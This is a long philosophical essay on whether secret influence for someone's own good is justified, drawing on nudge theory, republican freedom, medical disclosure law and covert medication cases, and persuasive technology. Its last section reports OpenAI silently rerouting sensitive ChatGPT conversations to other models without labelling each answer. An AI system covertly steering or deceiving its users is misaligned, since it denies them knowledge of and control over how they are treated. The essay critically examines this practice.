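An influencer could rebut the argument from knowledge in a particular case by showing that he knows something relevant that the person doesn't. He would also need evidence of her own aims from before he began to influence her, such as a resolution she keeps making and breaking. The opinions of people who have tried both options would help, especially if he didn't influence those opinions. Dworkin puts a heavy burden of proof on authorities to justify laws that restrict people for their own good. An influencer who works in secret has a stronger reason than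 the authorities to accept that burden, because nobody else can check his evidence.

The fitness company could meet some of these demands. It may know from thousands of users how many beginners give up when their progress looks slow, which a new runner can't know. But this is knowledge about means, and it doesn't tell the company whether she would rather keep running with a false figure or risk giving up with a true one. Suppose the company told 100 former users the truth, and 70 were glad of the deception while 30 were angry. It still wouldn't know which group the next beginner belonged to, though it could probably find out by asking her when she signed up.

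## Does it matter how much power the influencer has?

The fitness company could ask each new runner whether she would mind an inflated figure, but nothing forces it to. She can't insist on being asked, because she doesn't know the figure might be inflated. Even if the company guesses her wishes correctly, she still depends on its willingness to guess carefully and act on its guess.

Philosophers in the republican tradition, whose ideal is a citizen with no master, think this kind of dependence is bad in itself. Philip Pettit, a leading republican, holds that one person dominates another in a choice to the extent that he has a power to interfere in it that the other doesn't control, even if he never uses that power. On this view, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. Someone who defines freedom as the absence of actual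 interference would have to say the slave is free while the kindness lasts.

Interference can also occur without domination. In another of Pettit's examples, someone who wants to eat less sugar gives his partner the key to the candy cabinet, on the understanding that he can have it back at 24 hours' notice. His partner interferes by keeping the cabinet locked but doesn't dominate him, because he sets the terms. He doesn't need to supervise her to stay in control, just as a rider can let a horse go where it likes and still be in control, as long as the rider would pull on the reins if it went the wrong way.

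Hidden influence is a special problem on this view, because people can't stop influence they don't notice. If a woman secretly replaces the sugar in her partner's coffee with sweetener, he can't ask for the sugar back. She might do it out of kindness, and he might have agreed if she had asked, but he has no control over it. His silence also looks like contentment, so she can't tell from it whether he would object.

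### Can a democracy control hidden nudges?

In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt applies Pettit's idea to governments. He calls domination "alien control", and sets out the critics' objection roughly as follows:

- Letting officials nudge citizens gives them a power to influence citizens' lives.
- This power is alien control unless citizens control it, either directly or through others who act for them.
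- They can control it only if it is transparent enough.
- Nudging, by its nature, can't be transparent enough.
- So the power to nudge is alien control.

Grüne-Yanoff even says that the "mere mandate" to nudge makes citizens less free. The objection applies even if they can still choose the other option or the nudge gets them what they want, since a master's orders may also coincide with what his servants want.

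Schmidt rejects the fourth premise. Some critics support it by claiming that nudges stop working once people notice them. The experiments on disclosed defaults count against this claim, and Schmidt adds that even if openness made nudges a little weaker, governments should accept the loss. Other critics think people would have to recognise every nudge they meet. Schmidt requires only that Bovens's watchful person be able to use what she can learn about the government's kinds of nudge to work out when she is facing one.

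By this standard, many ordinary policies are no more transparent than nudges. A European shopper can't easily tell how subsidies and tariffs have affected the vegetables in front of her, and the rules for approving medicines are even more complicated. A pension scheme that enrols people unless they opt out is much easier to understand.

Transparency makes control possible but doesn't provide it. Pettit thinks citizens must share equally in influence over government, and that influence must push policy in a direction they want. Besides elections, this requires courts and regulators that can check the government, and public-interest groups that follow particular subjects closely and challenge officials. A citizen can then leave most nudges to others without giving up control. Schmidt thinks nudges suit this arrangement quite well. Schools and hospitals can adopt their own, with student representatives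 or ethics boards monitoring them, and governments often test nudges and publish the results. *Libertarian Paternalism and Susan Hurley's Political Philosophy* reaches very similar recommendations from a different conception of liberal democracy, so one can accept the practical advice without accepting Pettit's theory.

The argument shows that a democracy *could* control its nudges, which is all Schmidt claims. Whether citizens actually control their government's nudges depends on the country's courts, newspapers and campaigners. Even in a healthy democracy, someone who loses a vote has less control than the man with the candy cabinet, who only has to ask for the key.

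Schmidt's answer also does not cover several kinds of influence. He sets aside lies and deceit as plainly inappropriate, so a government that inflated people's running times could not use his answer to defend itself. Subliminal messages fail the watchful-person standard. Framing and anchoring (in which the first number people see shifts their later estimates towards it) are doubtful cases. Schmidt says they can be harder to spot, and advises more care with them where incentives are poor and oversight is weak, which he suggests may be true of American health care.

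It also doesn't cover the nudges of private companies, which usually aren't subject to public scrutiny or a vote. Health clubs, for example, sell long contracts to people who are too optimistic about how often they will exercise. Schmidt argues that this is a reason for more public nudging. A government could make companies change their default privacy settings, or put traffic-light labels on food whose packaging makes it look healthier than it is.

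Schmidt argues that unhappy customers' freedom to leave is a weak check on companies, because a lost customer rarely tells a company what to change, and people can't object to nudges they haven't noticed. A nudge that works also increases sales, so the market rewards it. If the running app's false 5 per cent keeps beginners subscribed, it will look like a success in the company's accounts. But the obvious remedy is a law against false measurements, which isn't a nudge.

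### Control over one's own thinking

Voting may not remove Hausman and Welch's worry that influence can reduce people's autonomy, by which they mean people's control over their own evaluations and deliberation. Their 2010 essay, which Collins (2018) quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, compares two employers. One offers a voluntary pension plan, giving her staff a new option. The other designs a plan around her staff's weaknesses in making decisions, so that they save more. The second employer leaves her staff's options almost untouched but reduces their autonomy.

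Hausman and Welch also compare a driver who wears a seat belt because the law requires it with a television viewer who brushes his teeth because of a subliminal message. The driver has weighed her options, though the law has limited them, while the viewer hasn't weighed anything. They think influence like the message may threaten liberty more than the seat-belt law does, partly because it is "so open to abuse".

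Gingerich (2015), in *The Political Morality of Nudges in Healthcare*, mentions two worries philosophers have about nudges: the relationship they create between a government and its citizens, and their effect on people's capacity to deliberate. Schmidt's answer deals mainly with the relationship. Even if Parliament approved the message about teeth and reviewed it every year, viewers would still brush their teeth without weighing the reasons to do so.

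Hausman and Welch accept unavoidable influence, and they don't object to cooling-off periods, which give people time to think without pushing them either way. But they insist that deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even when chance would have affected the choice just as strongly. The amount of power matters here too, because the more of someone's judgments an influencer shapes, the fewer independent judgments that person can use to assess the influencer.

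### Kant on paternal government

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant described a government that treats its people as a father treats his children. It decides how they ought to be happy, and they wait passively. He called this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because it takes away all their freedom and leaves them without rights. They have to rely on the ruler's judgment about their happiness and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all.

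Kant rejected even benevolent paternalism by governments, according to the interpretation in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2004). The Kant Lexicon's *Despotism* explains that he denied citizens' happiness was a proper aim of the state. He contrasted despotic government with "patriotic" government, which treats citizens as independent people who can determine their happiness for themselves.

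Kant's charge is far too strong for a pension default that an employee can escape by filling in a form. He was writing about a whole constitution, and even there few people would prefer a cruel tyrant to an indulgent one. But his point about kindness applies to much milder arrangements. If a benevolent ruler loses interest in his subjects' happiness, they have no right they can appeal to. Secrecy can make their position worse in one respect. The subjects of an openly paternal king at least know that he treats them as children, but people whom a government secretly steers may think they govern themselves and so see no need to demand more control.

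### Friends, parents, employers, states and firms

Most secret influence comes from people with much less power than Kant's ruler. The table describes typical cases, so a rich friend or a tiny state might not fit it.

| Influencer | Advantage in knowledge | Own gain | People reached | Ease of leaving | Answerable to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | Small, but may know the person well | Usually small | One or a few | Fairly easy, if painful | Mutual friends, if they find out |
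| Parent | Large, shrinking as the child grows | Some, such as a quiet evening | Their children | Almost impossible for a young child | The other parent, relatives, sometimes a court |
| Employer | Large about the business, small about private life | Often large | A few to many thousands | Costly | Unions, works councils, courts |
| State | Large about policy, small about most individuals | Votes or savings | Potentially everyone | Very hard | Voters, courts, the press |
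| Dominant firm | Large about customers' behaviour and its own methods | Large and direct | Perhaps millions | Hard, with few alternatives | Shareholders, and regulators if they look |

A parent's greater knowledge is the best reason to decide things for a small child, but it also makes the parent's mistakes harder for the child to catch. For adults, it matters what the influencer knows. Greenspan's 2003 article, which treats manipulation as a kind of unfairness, describes someone who cheers up a depressed friend by steering her attention to the good things in her life. Announcing the plan might spoil it, and a close friend may have good reason to think she won't mind being influenced this way. A firm's data on thousands of runners doesn't give it good reason to think a runner won't mind.

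An influencer's opinion is less useful as evidence when the influencer stands to gain. If a friend with nothing to gain believes that only a secret plan will work, that belief is some evidence that it's true. The same belief is weaker evidence when it comes from a company that profits from the plan, because the company would find it convenient whether or not it was true. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, whom Schmidt cites, argue that markets systematically reward companies for tricking their customers. Personal gain doesn't prove that an influence is harmful, though, and some health clubs do use nudges to get their members to exercise more.

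Suppose a trick helps nine people in ten and harms the tenth. A friend who tries it on one person will probably do some good, and can stop if she looks unhappy. A firm that uses it on ten million people should expect to help about nine million and harm about a million. The trick is no worse on average, but the firm can't call the harm bad luck, and it has the money and enough users to test whether an honest method would work as well.

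Being able to leave protects people only if they know they have a reason to. Someone who feels that a friend is managing her can see less of him, but a young child can't leave home, and an employee may need her wages. People who can't leave need to be able to complain instead, and secrecy prevents that too. Power can even have some of the same effects as secrecy. Greenspan describes a boss who presents every unpleasant task as a favour, because he could have assigned a worse one. His staff may see what he is doing, but they have to treat him as their benefactor and can't discuss the terms openly.

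The state may be more accountable than a friend, since no court or newspaper watches for small plots between friends. We worry less about friends because they have little power over each other, and what one can do to the other, the other can usually do back. A dominant firm has the weakest case of the five for acting in secret, because it can have something like a state's reach with little more outside scrutiny than a friend, and it gains directly from what people do.

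### Manipulation by the weaker party

Greenspan thinks manipulation is unfair when the manipulator takes more than a fair share of power over someone else's choices. This gives subordinates a possible excuse, because the terms may have been unfair to begin with. Her example is an employee who gets her boss to do something he wouldn't have considered if he had known it was her idea. She calls manipulation that makes up for existing unfairness "compensatory". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions similar cases, including manipulation by prisoners. Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, suggests that this may be a quiet way of fighting back.

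People in these positions usually manipulate for their own sake. A paternalistic case would be an assistant whose boss is working himself to exhaustion and won't discuss his health with junior staff. She falsely tells him that clients have cancelled so that he will go home early. She can truthfully say that he wouldn't let her raise the issue openly. Wolmar had no such excuse, because he could have talked to his wife whenever he liked. When powerful people excuse manipulation by pointing to the lack of an honest conversation, they could often have started one themselves.

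But the assistant's weakness only counters the complaint that she has taken an unfair share of power. It doesn't show that she is right about his health, or that speaking to his family wouldn't have worked. She also isn't weak in every respect. Noggle quotes the political scientist Robert Dahl, who says that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something the second otherwise wouldn't do. An assistant who controls her boss's diary, letters and telephone may have a good deal of power over him in this sense.

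Greenspan also warns of a "tyranny of the weak", in which someone forces another person either to put up with abuse or to look aggressive in front of people who sympathise with the abuser. She leaves open how far powerlessness justifies manipulation. One reasonable limit is that powerlessness can excuse manipulation only as a way to get a hearing that someone has unfairly refused. A boss who is led to think an idea is his own can still judge whether it is good. But the boss whose assistant tricks him into believing his clients have cancelled lacks the facts he needs to decide whether to go home.

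### Does a benevolent influencer need a check?

Checks on power guard against mistakes as well as abuse, so even an influencer who truly wants what is best for others needs them. Emile's tutor devoted his life to his pupil, and the marriage he arranged still failed. Other people also can't easily tell whether a secret influencer is kind, since a selfish one would claim to be kind too. And when companies change owners or governments lose elections, their successors may inherit the methods without the good intentions.

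If an influencer were always kind, never wrong and never replaced, a republican would still say that the people he influences have a master. Someone who cares only about welfare would say that they have nothing to complain about. No evidence about results could settle this disagreement. The republican answer seems to have the awkward consequence that our friends dominate us, since any of them could deceive us tomorrow and we can't fully control whether they do. Pettit's definition makes domination a matter of degree, so a republican can reply that friends' power over each other is usually small and roughly equal.

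The justification for the imaginary influencer mostly doesn't apply to real ones, because real ones make mistakes. If they care about the people they influence, they should want somebody to look for those mistakes. A check may take time and money, and in an emergency there may be no time for one.

### Single acts and standing permissions

A wife who hides her sleeping pills because she fears her husband will kill himself tonight may have no time to consult anyone. Her reasons, such as something he said at dinner, are about tonight. Even if they are excellent, they don't entitle her to manage his life in secret from then on.

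A permission to act secretly "whenever necessary" covers occasions that haven't happened yet, so nobody can examine the facts that are supposed to justify each use. The permission gives the influencer power over the other person even on days when he doesn't use it, and Grüne-Yanoff objected to the government's mandate to nudge for this reason. The influencer usually also decides what counts as necessary. A series of single acts can have much the same effect. If the wife goes on to screen her husband's calls and then read his letters, each time for a good reason, he ends up under her control even though nobody decided that he should be.

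The other person's agreement doesn't remove the problem. As Schmidt points out, consenting to a power is different from keeping control of it. Greenspan imagines that Ulysses's crew mutiny while he is tied to the mast. He agreed to the ropes, which now allow his crew to betray him. Someone who wants a standing permission should therefore accept a limited purpose, an end date, a third party who can see each use, and a way for the other person to cancel the arrangement. With these protections, a standing permission may be easier to defend than a single hurried act, because people can argue about the rule before anyone uses it.

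The fitness company can't justify adding two points as an emergency measure, because it does so for every beginner, including people who haven't downloaded the app yet. It would have to justify a standing permission, which it hasn't yet asked anyone to give.

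## When do medicine and law allow treatment without telling the patient?

Doctors are allowed to keep some things from some patients, whereas nobody has given the fitness company permission to deceive its users. Courts and professional bodies have written rules for doctors that cover information that might itself harm the patient, placebos passed off as real drugs, and medicine hidden in the food or drink of someone who lacks the capacity to decide whether to take it.

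### Information that might harm the patient

In 1959 a Washington neurosurgeon, William Spence, operated on the spine of Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old FBI clerk with severe back pain. Spence knew to expect paralysis in about one in a hundred of these operations, but he didn't mention the risk. When Canterbury's mother asked whether the operation was serious, he said it was no more serious than any other. The day after the operation, Canterbury fell from his hospital bed. A few hours later he couldn't move his legs, and he still needed crutches nine years later.

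Spence gave two reasons for his silence. A warning might deter patients from surgery they needed, or upset them so much that the operation failed. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted only the second kind of reason. The judges held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. They allowed an exception, usually called therapeutic privilege, for patients whom the information itself would harm. Some patients become too ill or distraught to decide rationally when they hear of a risk, and for others the shock makes treatment harder.

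The court limited this exception. The doctor must foresee a dangerous reaction to the disclosure, and even then he may have to tell a close relative instead. He must also produce the evidence for his silence, since usually only he has it. Spence had no evidence that Canterbury was unusually fragile, and he could have told the mother when she telephoned. The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether Spence's silence had been reasonable.

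British judges took longer to reach this position. In the 1985 case *Sidaway*, Lord Diplock would have let doctors withhold any information that a responsible body of medical opinion thought should be withheld. Lord Scarman started from the patient's right to decide, and would have excused silence about a significant risk only if the doctor reasonably believed that a warning would damage the patient's health. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court largely adopted Scarman's view.

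In 1999 Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting her first baby. Diabetic mothers have a 9 to 10 per cent risk that the baby's shoulders will be too wide to pass through the pelvis. Her obstetrician, Dina McLellan, didn't tell her this, although Montgomery had said more than once that she was worried about the baby's size. McLellan thought serious injury to the baby was very unlikely, and that if she told diabetic patients about the problem, they would all ask for a caesarean, which she believed was not in their interests. During the birth the baby's shoulders got stuck, and he went short of oxygen in the 12 minutes before McLellan could deliver him. He has cerebral palsy, which a planned caesarean would have prevented.

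The court decided for Montgomery. Under its ruling, a doctor may choose not to tell a patient about a risk if he reasonably considers that disclosure would be "seriously detrimental to the patient's health". The judges didn't define the full scope of this exception, because it plainly didn't cover McLellan's case. They added that a doctor needn't discuss the risks with a patient who says she would rather not hear about them.

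The American Medical Association is stricter than either court. In June 2006 it rejected therapeutic privilege altogether (O'Reilly, *AMA: Doctors must tell patients the whole story*, 2006). Its present rule lets doctors withhold information without the patient's knowledge or consent only in an emergency, when the patient can't make an informed decision, and they must tell the patient once the emergency is over. Doctors may break bad news gradually, but they need a definite plan for disclosing all of it. An American doctor could therefore comply with *Canterbury* and still break the profession's code. Canadian courts have also recognised the privilege. In *A Critique of Canadian Jurisprudence on the Therapeutic Privilege Exception*, Hadskis (2018) accepts that it may be necessary in truly exceptional cases but argues that judges should limit it strictly.

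### Why a likely refusal doesn't count as harm

Both courts refused to treat the patient's likely refusal as a reason for silence. It may seem odd to worry about a patient's distress and ignore the chance that she will turn down an operation and die. But an exception for refusals would undo the rule:

- A doctor must disclose a risk if it would probably matter to the patient's decision.
- A risk that matters to her decision is one that might lead her to refuse.
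- So if a possible refusal excused silence, doctors could withhold the very risks they have a duty to disclose.

The two harms also have different causes. Hearing the news causes distress whatever the patient decides, while the harm of refusing treatment comes from a choice she is entitled to make. The doctor can try to change her mind by explaining why he recommends the treatment, as the Supreme Court told doctors in McLellan's position to do.

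The distinction is less clear when a patient panics. The judges in *Canterbury* accepted distress that prevents a rational decision as a proper reason for withholding information, but a doctor who dislikes a patient's answer may be tempted to call it panic. Requiring evidence about the particular patient helps guard against this. McLellan had no such evidence about Montgomery. She withheld the information from diabetic women as a general policy, and there was little reason to single out Montgomery, a science graduate who had worked for a drug company, for special protection.

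McLellan's reasoning was also less reliable than she thought. She would have offered Montgomery a caesarean if she had expected the baby to weigh more than 4 kilograms. She predicted 3.9 kilograms, but for a date five days before the planned delivery, and she ignored the scan's 10 per cent margin of error. She later accepted that an estimate for the planned delivery date would have been over 4 kilograms. The baby weighed 4.25 kilograms. If Montgomery had known why his size mattered, she could have asked how accurate the estimate was.

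To Lady Hale, one of the judges, McLellan's view looked like a moral preference for vaginal birth rather than a purely medical judgment. A doctor knows more than her patient about how often a baby's shoulders get stuck, but this doesn't make her a better judge of how much a vaginal birth is worth to the patient.

The fitness company's excuse is that the runner might give up if she knew the truth. Neither court would accept that excuse from a doctor, even if the doctor had only stayed silent.

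### Placebos given as real drugs

Doctors who use placebos rarely give sugar pills. American Medical News (2012) reported a 2008 survey of American internists and rheumatologists. The doctors most often used over-the-counter painkillers (41 per cent) and vitamins (38 per cent) as placebos, while 13 per cent used antibiotics and 2 per cent sugar pills. Only 5 per cent told patients that the treatment was a placebo. Most (68 per cent) called it a medicine that might help but was not typically used for the patient's condition. This description may be true, but it leaves the patient thinking that the doctor expects the drug to act on her illness.

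The American Medical Association currently permits a doctor to use a placebo only if he explains to the patient that comparing different medicines, including a placebo, may help them understand her condition, and she gives general consent to its use. He needn't then tell her which pill is the placebo or when she will take it. Some researchers recommend a similar arrangement for experiments, called authorised deception. The doctor also may not use a placebo just to quieten a difficult patient, since that would put his convenience before her welfare.

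Many doctors disliked the rule when the association's ethics council proposed it in June 2006. The magazine Patient Care reported lengthy protests from the delegates, which it saw as a sign that placebos were common in everyday practice. Relias Media's *Placebo therapy without patient consent unethical* (2006) reports that delegates heard many examples in which a patient's knowledge "would nullify the placebo effect". The delegates sent the proposal back, but the association adopted a placebo rule that November.

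A good case for deceptive placebos would combine this point with two others. The first is that a vitamin pill is cheap and fairly safe. The second is that the patient came to feel better and cares more about whether the pill helps than about being right about why, so she might be quite content with a trick that relieved her pain.

The claim that deception is necessary is the weakest part of the argument, because patients in trials have reported relief from placebos they knew were placebos. The association also points out that doctors can produce a similar effect through skilful reassurance. A doctor who thinks a patient would not mind being deceived can ask for her general consent.

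Deception can also do medical harm. A patient who thinks a vitamin treated her illness may take it again instead of seeing a doctor when something worse is wrong. Antibiotics have side effects even when they do nothing for the condition. Once patients know doctors deceive people this way, they have a reason to doubt real prescriptions. Sidgwick expected doctors' lies to damage trust in this way. The best remaining case for deception is a patient in pain for whom every honest method has failed.

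But the rule defines a placebo as something that the *doctor* believes has no specific effect on the condition, so a doctor who wrongly thinks that vitamins cure colds has nothing to disclose. Anne Barnhill's *Clinical Use of Placebos* (2012) considers a stricter policy that would require doctors to defer to the medical community's view of which treatments work. Patients would then learn that most doctors regard the pill as a placebo, even when their own doctor thinks it works.

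### Medicine hidden in coffee

The law allows undisclosed treatment most readily for people who can't make the decision themselves. In England and Wales, staff may sometimes hide medicine in such a person's food or drink (covert medication). The Court of Protection decides questions about the welfare of adults who lack mental capacity. Its judgment in *An NHS Trust v XB & Ors* (2020) shows how the procedure for covert medication should work and how it can go wrong.

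XB was a man in his fifties in a high-security mental hospital. He had paranoid schizophrenia that had not responded to treatment. His blood pressure had reached 231, and anything above 180 is severe, but he refused tablets to lower it.

*Assessing capacity.* Staff must first establish that the person can't make this particular decision. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, someone lacks capacity if he can't understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. Staff must explain things in a way that suits him, for example in simple language or with pictures, before they conclude that he can't understand. XB understood what high blood pressure does to people. But because of his delusions, he believed that the staff were lying about his diagnosis to harm or control him, so he couldn't weigh the risks to himself.

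*Deciding best interests.* Staff then have to ask what would be best for him socially and psychologically as well as medically, as far as possible from his own point of view. The judge, Mrs Justice Theis, considered four options. The hospital could stop trying to treat him, or keep offering tablets that XB would refuse, but either would probably lead to serious illness or an early death. It could force him to take the medicine, but a struggle might raise his blood pressure further, and no long-acting injection existed. Or it could hide the medicine. The main risk of hiding it was that he would find out, which would confirm his suspicion that the staff were deceiving him.

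Without this comparison, incapacity wouldn't have been enough to justify hiding the treatment. Someone who can't weigh up a treatment may still take it willingly, in which case there is no reason to hide it.

*Consulting other people.* Guidance from the health institute NICE requires a best-interests meeting before anyone is given covert medication, Doughty Street Chambers reports. XB's hospital held one in September 2019 but didn't invite his brother and sister, which it later admitted was a mistake. A doctor had spoken to the brother just beforehand. According to the notes, the family preferred that the hospital not medicate XB against his wishes, but would accept it if his life was in danger.

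The Royal College of Psychiatrists tells doctors to keep clear records of the decision to treat covertly and review it regularly. XB's clinical team reviewed his treatment every week. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Covert medication and deprivation of liberty* illustrates the need for this with a 2016 case, in which a care home was secretly giving a 92-year-old woman strong sedatives. This came to light only when somebody challenged the legal authorisation for keeping her there, and her care plan contained no conditions about the drugs. After that case, Weatherill's *Covert Medication* (2016) advised care homes to involve the family, tell the body that supervises the authorisation about the drugs and any change in them, and keep the decision under review.

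Staff don't always need to go to court if everyone agrees and they have followed the law and the guidance. But under the court's January 2020 guidance, an application is "highly probable" if somebody concerned for the person disagrees, or if the treatment seriously interferes with the person's human rights. Covert medication does interfere with the right to respect for private life. XB's brother and sister didn't oppose it outright, but they repeatedly asked for an independent decision, partly so that they could keep supporting him without having been part of the plan to medicate him secretly.

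The hospital put the medicine in XB's coffee in the autumn of 2019. He found out on 30 November and refused to take any more. His psychiatrist wrote to explain that the drug had worked and might save his life, and offered him a choice of medicine. In March 2020 XB agreed in writing to take medicine, but withdrew his agreement twelve days later. The hospital began hiding a different drug in April, a week after its lawyers said it needed to apply to the court. It applied in August, and the court heard the case in December.

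Theis ruled that the covert treatment was lawful but criticised the delay in applying to the court. An earlier application would have given XB a lawyer to speak for him. By the time she heard the case, the hospital had been secretly treating him for more than seven months and was already planning to tell him.

The evidence that secrecy was necessary was unusually good, because the hospital had already tried being open with XB and that had failed. But the psychiatrist thought XB knew about the second secret, because XB had reportedly been asking his solicitor about it.

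### People who are told, and people who aren't

XB couldn't object to treatment he didn't know about, so his family, the lawyers and the judge had to know about it and be able to object for him. The case *Re A* shows how weak this protection becomes when the treatment is also kept secret from people who could object for the patient.

A, a young woman with a mild learning disability, autism, epilepsy and a condition that had prevented puberty, refused hormone treatment. The court found that her mother was discouraging her from accepting it. From December 2020, staff at A's care home offered her tablets each day and, when she refused, crushed them into her food. The Court of Appeal's *Re A (Covert Medication: Residence)* (2024) recounts that the judge who approved this also kept it from the mother, in case she told A. For two years the mother and her lawyers took part in hearings about A without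 knowing that closed hearings were also taking place.

The treatment succeeded in bringing A through puberty. But the Official Solicitor, who represented her, didn't oppose the plan, and a new judge, Mr Justice Poole, later observed that there was no prospect of an appeal because nobody dissented. Several people outside the care home knew about the plan, but not A, who was the person most likely to challenge it. The secrecy also misled members of the public who were observing the case. Martin (2024), one of these observers, writes that they had published an inaccurate account of the case and that it "shook our faith in open justice".

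Ending the secrecy proved difficult. According to the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *No 'exit plan'* (2022), Poole thought covert medication "unsustainable in the long run" and ordered a plan for ending it, including whether and how to tell A. He told A's mother about the medication in September 2022 but forbade her to tell A. The following year, staff told A that she had been through puberty, but not that the medication had caused it. In 2024 Poole decided that the covert treatment should stop, that A should be told about it, and that she should go home. The local authority and the Official Solicitor appealed, but the Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Where every option is problematic*.

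XB's psychiatrist had faced the same problem. None of the guidance he found on covert treatment covered how to end it. Yet the longer staff keep the secret, the more deception they will have to admit, and a patient who recovers enough to understand the explanation will also realise that people he trusted deceived him every day. The original decision should therefore include a plan for ending the secrecy, while those making it can still choose a method that will be easier to explain.

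### Competent adults who reason badly

Suppose a competent man has blood pressure as high as XB's and refuses tablets because a neighbour once reacted badly to one. He knows that he is ill and that the neighbour's reaction was rare, but he can't stop thinking about it. Without treatment he may die, just as XB would have. If it was right to hide medicine in XB's coffee, why would it be wrong to hide it in this man's?

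Some judges have sympathized with this reasoning. In *Sidaway*, Lord Bridge stressed how easily patients make irrational judgments about medical risks, and Lord Diplock thought that volunteering a risk could only deter a patient from treatment she needed. Capacity also varies by degree, but the law has to draw a line. Someone just above the line may reason almost as badly as someone just below it, so it seems arbitrary to deceive the person below it for his own good and let the person above it die.

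The competent man's ability to listen to reason isn't a sufficient answer, because he might listen and still refuse. Lord Templeman gave a better answer in the same case, accepting that patients have a right to make even an unbalanced and irrational decision. On this view, capacity matters because it determines who gets to decide, and a competent person keeps that right even when they decide badly. Someone who cares only about welfare will find this unsatisfying, since some people will die of mistakes their doctors could have prevented. The Supreme Court accepted this sort of result in *Montgomery*, where it wanted the law to treat patients, as far as possible, as adults who live with the consequences of their choices.

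Mill's argument from knowledge applies here too. Patients differ in how much they care about living longer, avoiding pain or keeping their bodies intact, and the Supreme Court pointed out that doctors can't learn from medical training how to rank these things for someone else. A refusal that looks like bad reasoning may reflect a value the patient hasn't mentioned. XB's doctors had a diagnosis to explain why he couldn't weigh the evidence, but a doctor who suspects a competent patient of poor reasoning may have little to go on except the refusal. *Canterbury* warned against assuming that ordinary patients are unstable or perverse.

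The safeguards would also be hard to apply to the competent man. XB's family and the court could stand in for him because he couldn't decide for himself. Nobody has that role for the competent man, and a doctor who consulted his family without telling him would be keeping a second secret from him.

The arbitrariness of the line is a real difficulty, but it is at least as strong a reason not to deceive the people just below it. XB's hospital had been unsure which side of the line he was on. At a 2019 meeting about some urological tests, one member of staff thought he had the capacity to decide about them, but a psychiatrist questioned whether that assessment had been thorough. Staff who want to treat someone secretly also have a motive to find that he lacks capacity, so a borderline case is a reason to explain the treatment again, or to get an independent assessment, before giving it secretly.

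A competent adult can still choose not to be told. The American Medical Association encourages doctors to ask patients how much they want to know, ideally before there is any news, and to respect a genuine request to tell someone else instead. The man with the frightening neighbour could ask his doctor to discuss the rare side effects with his sister instead of with him.

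## May software or an AI system secretly steer its users for their own good?

A patient who thinks her doctor withheld too much can complain to a professional body or sue. Programmers who began building products to change people's habits in the 1990s had little comparable guidance. *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander, 1999) proposed eight principles for them.

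Under their disclosure principle, designers should reveal their motives, methods and intended outcomes, "except when such disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal". They reasoned that people who know how a product is designed to persuade them may respond to it less, which would sometimes defeat a good purpose. This is a loose version of the argument from necessity, because the designer doesn't have to try an honest method first and nobody else has to agree that the goal is ethical.

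Under their accuracy principle, persuasive technology must never misinform people, even for their own good. They imagine a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to make an eating disorder less likely. People expect some dishonesty from a car salesman and watch for it, but they don't expect it from a scale and have no instinct for detecting it. If the girl found out, she might stop trusting all such devices. The principle rules out the fitness company's false 5 per cent. The company could still print the runner's best week in large type, and not say why if an explanation would spoil the effect.

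Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also asked students to invent troubling designs. One was a doll that shares secrets with a child so that the child will confide in it. The parents then search the recording to take better care of the child. The disclosure exception seems to allow this, since telling the child would defeat a goal that most people would call ethical. The other principles don't clearly forbid it. One requires close scrutiny of products that pass personal information to a third party, but doesn't ban them.

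### Interfaces that deceive people to help them

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) complained that researchers had focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored the helpful kind. They define benevolent deception as deception meant to benefit the user as well as the developer. Including the developer's benefit makes this broader than paternalism in Dworkin's sense.

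Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* recounts one of Adar's examples. The first electronic telephone exchanges, in the 1960s, sometimes misdirected calls, and the engineers let these calls go through to the wrong number instead of playing an error message. Most callers assumed they had misdialled, hung up and tried again. This spared them a confusing message, but it also protected the telephone company's reputation for reliability by letting them blame themselves for its mistakes.

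Researchers have also experimented with rehabilitation robots that under-report how hard a patient is pushing, so that she overcomes her sense of weakness and recovers faster. These robots are much closer to the fitness app, though they make her progress look smaller instead of larger. A therapist can supervise the patient and ask her beforehand whether the robot may mislead her. Without supervision the deception could be dangerous, because a patient who doesn't know how hard she is pushing may not know when to stop.

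Pacific Standard compares the robot to a personal trainer who covers the treadmill's display so that a client will run faster. But the client can see that the display is covered. The magazine also suggests that people who dislike such lies can easily change the settings, but they can do so only if they know about the lies.

### ChatGPT's switches and Claude's reminders

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon pass some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to one of its slower reasoning models, even if the user had chosen a different model. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after months of talking to ChatGPT had sued the company. OpenAI said the change would give people more helpful answers, but it also had its legal position to consider.

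Later that month, subscribers who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, noticed that some answers were written in a different style. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that OpenAI was testing the system, which switched models one message at a time. ChatGPT would name the model in use if asked. Many subscribers objected that they were adults paying for a particular model, and that ordinary emotional remarks could trigger a switch. OpenAI kept the system. In October it began sending such messages to an updated version of its faster GPT-5 model, and in February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

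In Bovens's terms, OpenAI had disclosed the type of influence and left people to discover each use of it. A watchful user could find out by asking, but someone in acute distress is unlikely to wonder which model is answering her. OpenAI could have labelled each rerouted answer. It might reply that a label would make some distressed people feel judged and leave, but it would need evidence for this. In late October 2025 it reported that an updated model gave 65 to 80 per cent fewer unsatisfactory responses in several kinds of sensitive conversation. That is some reason to prefer the updated model, but OpenAI judged the answers by its own standards, and the figures don't show whether users fared better or whether not announcing the switch helped.

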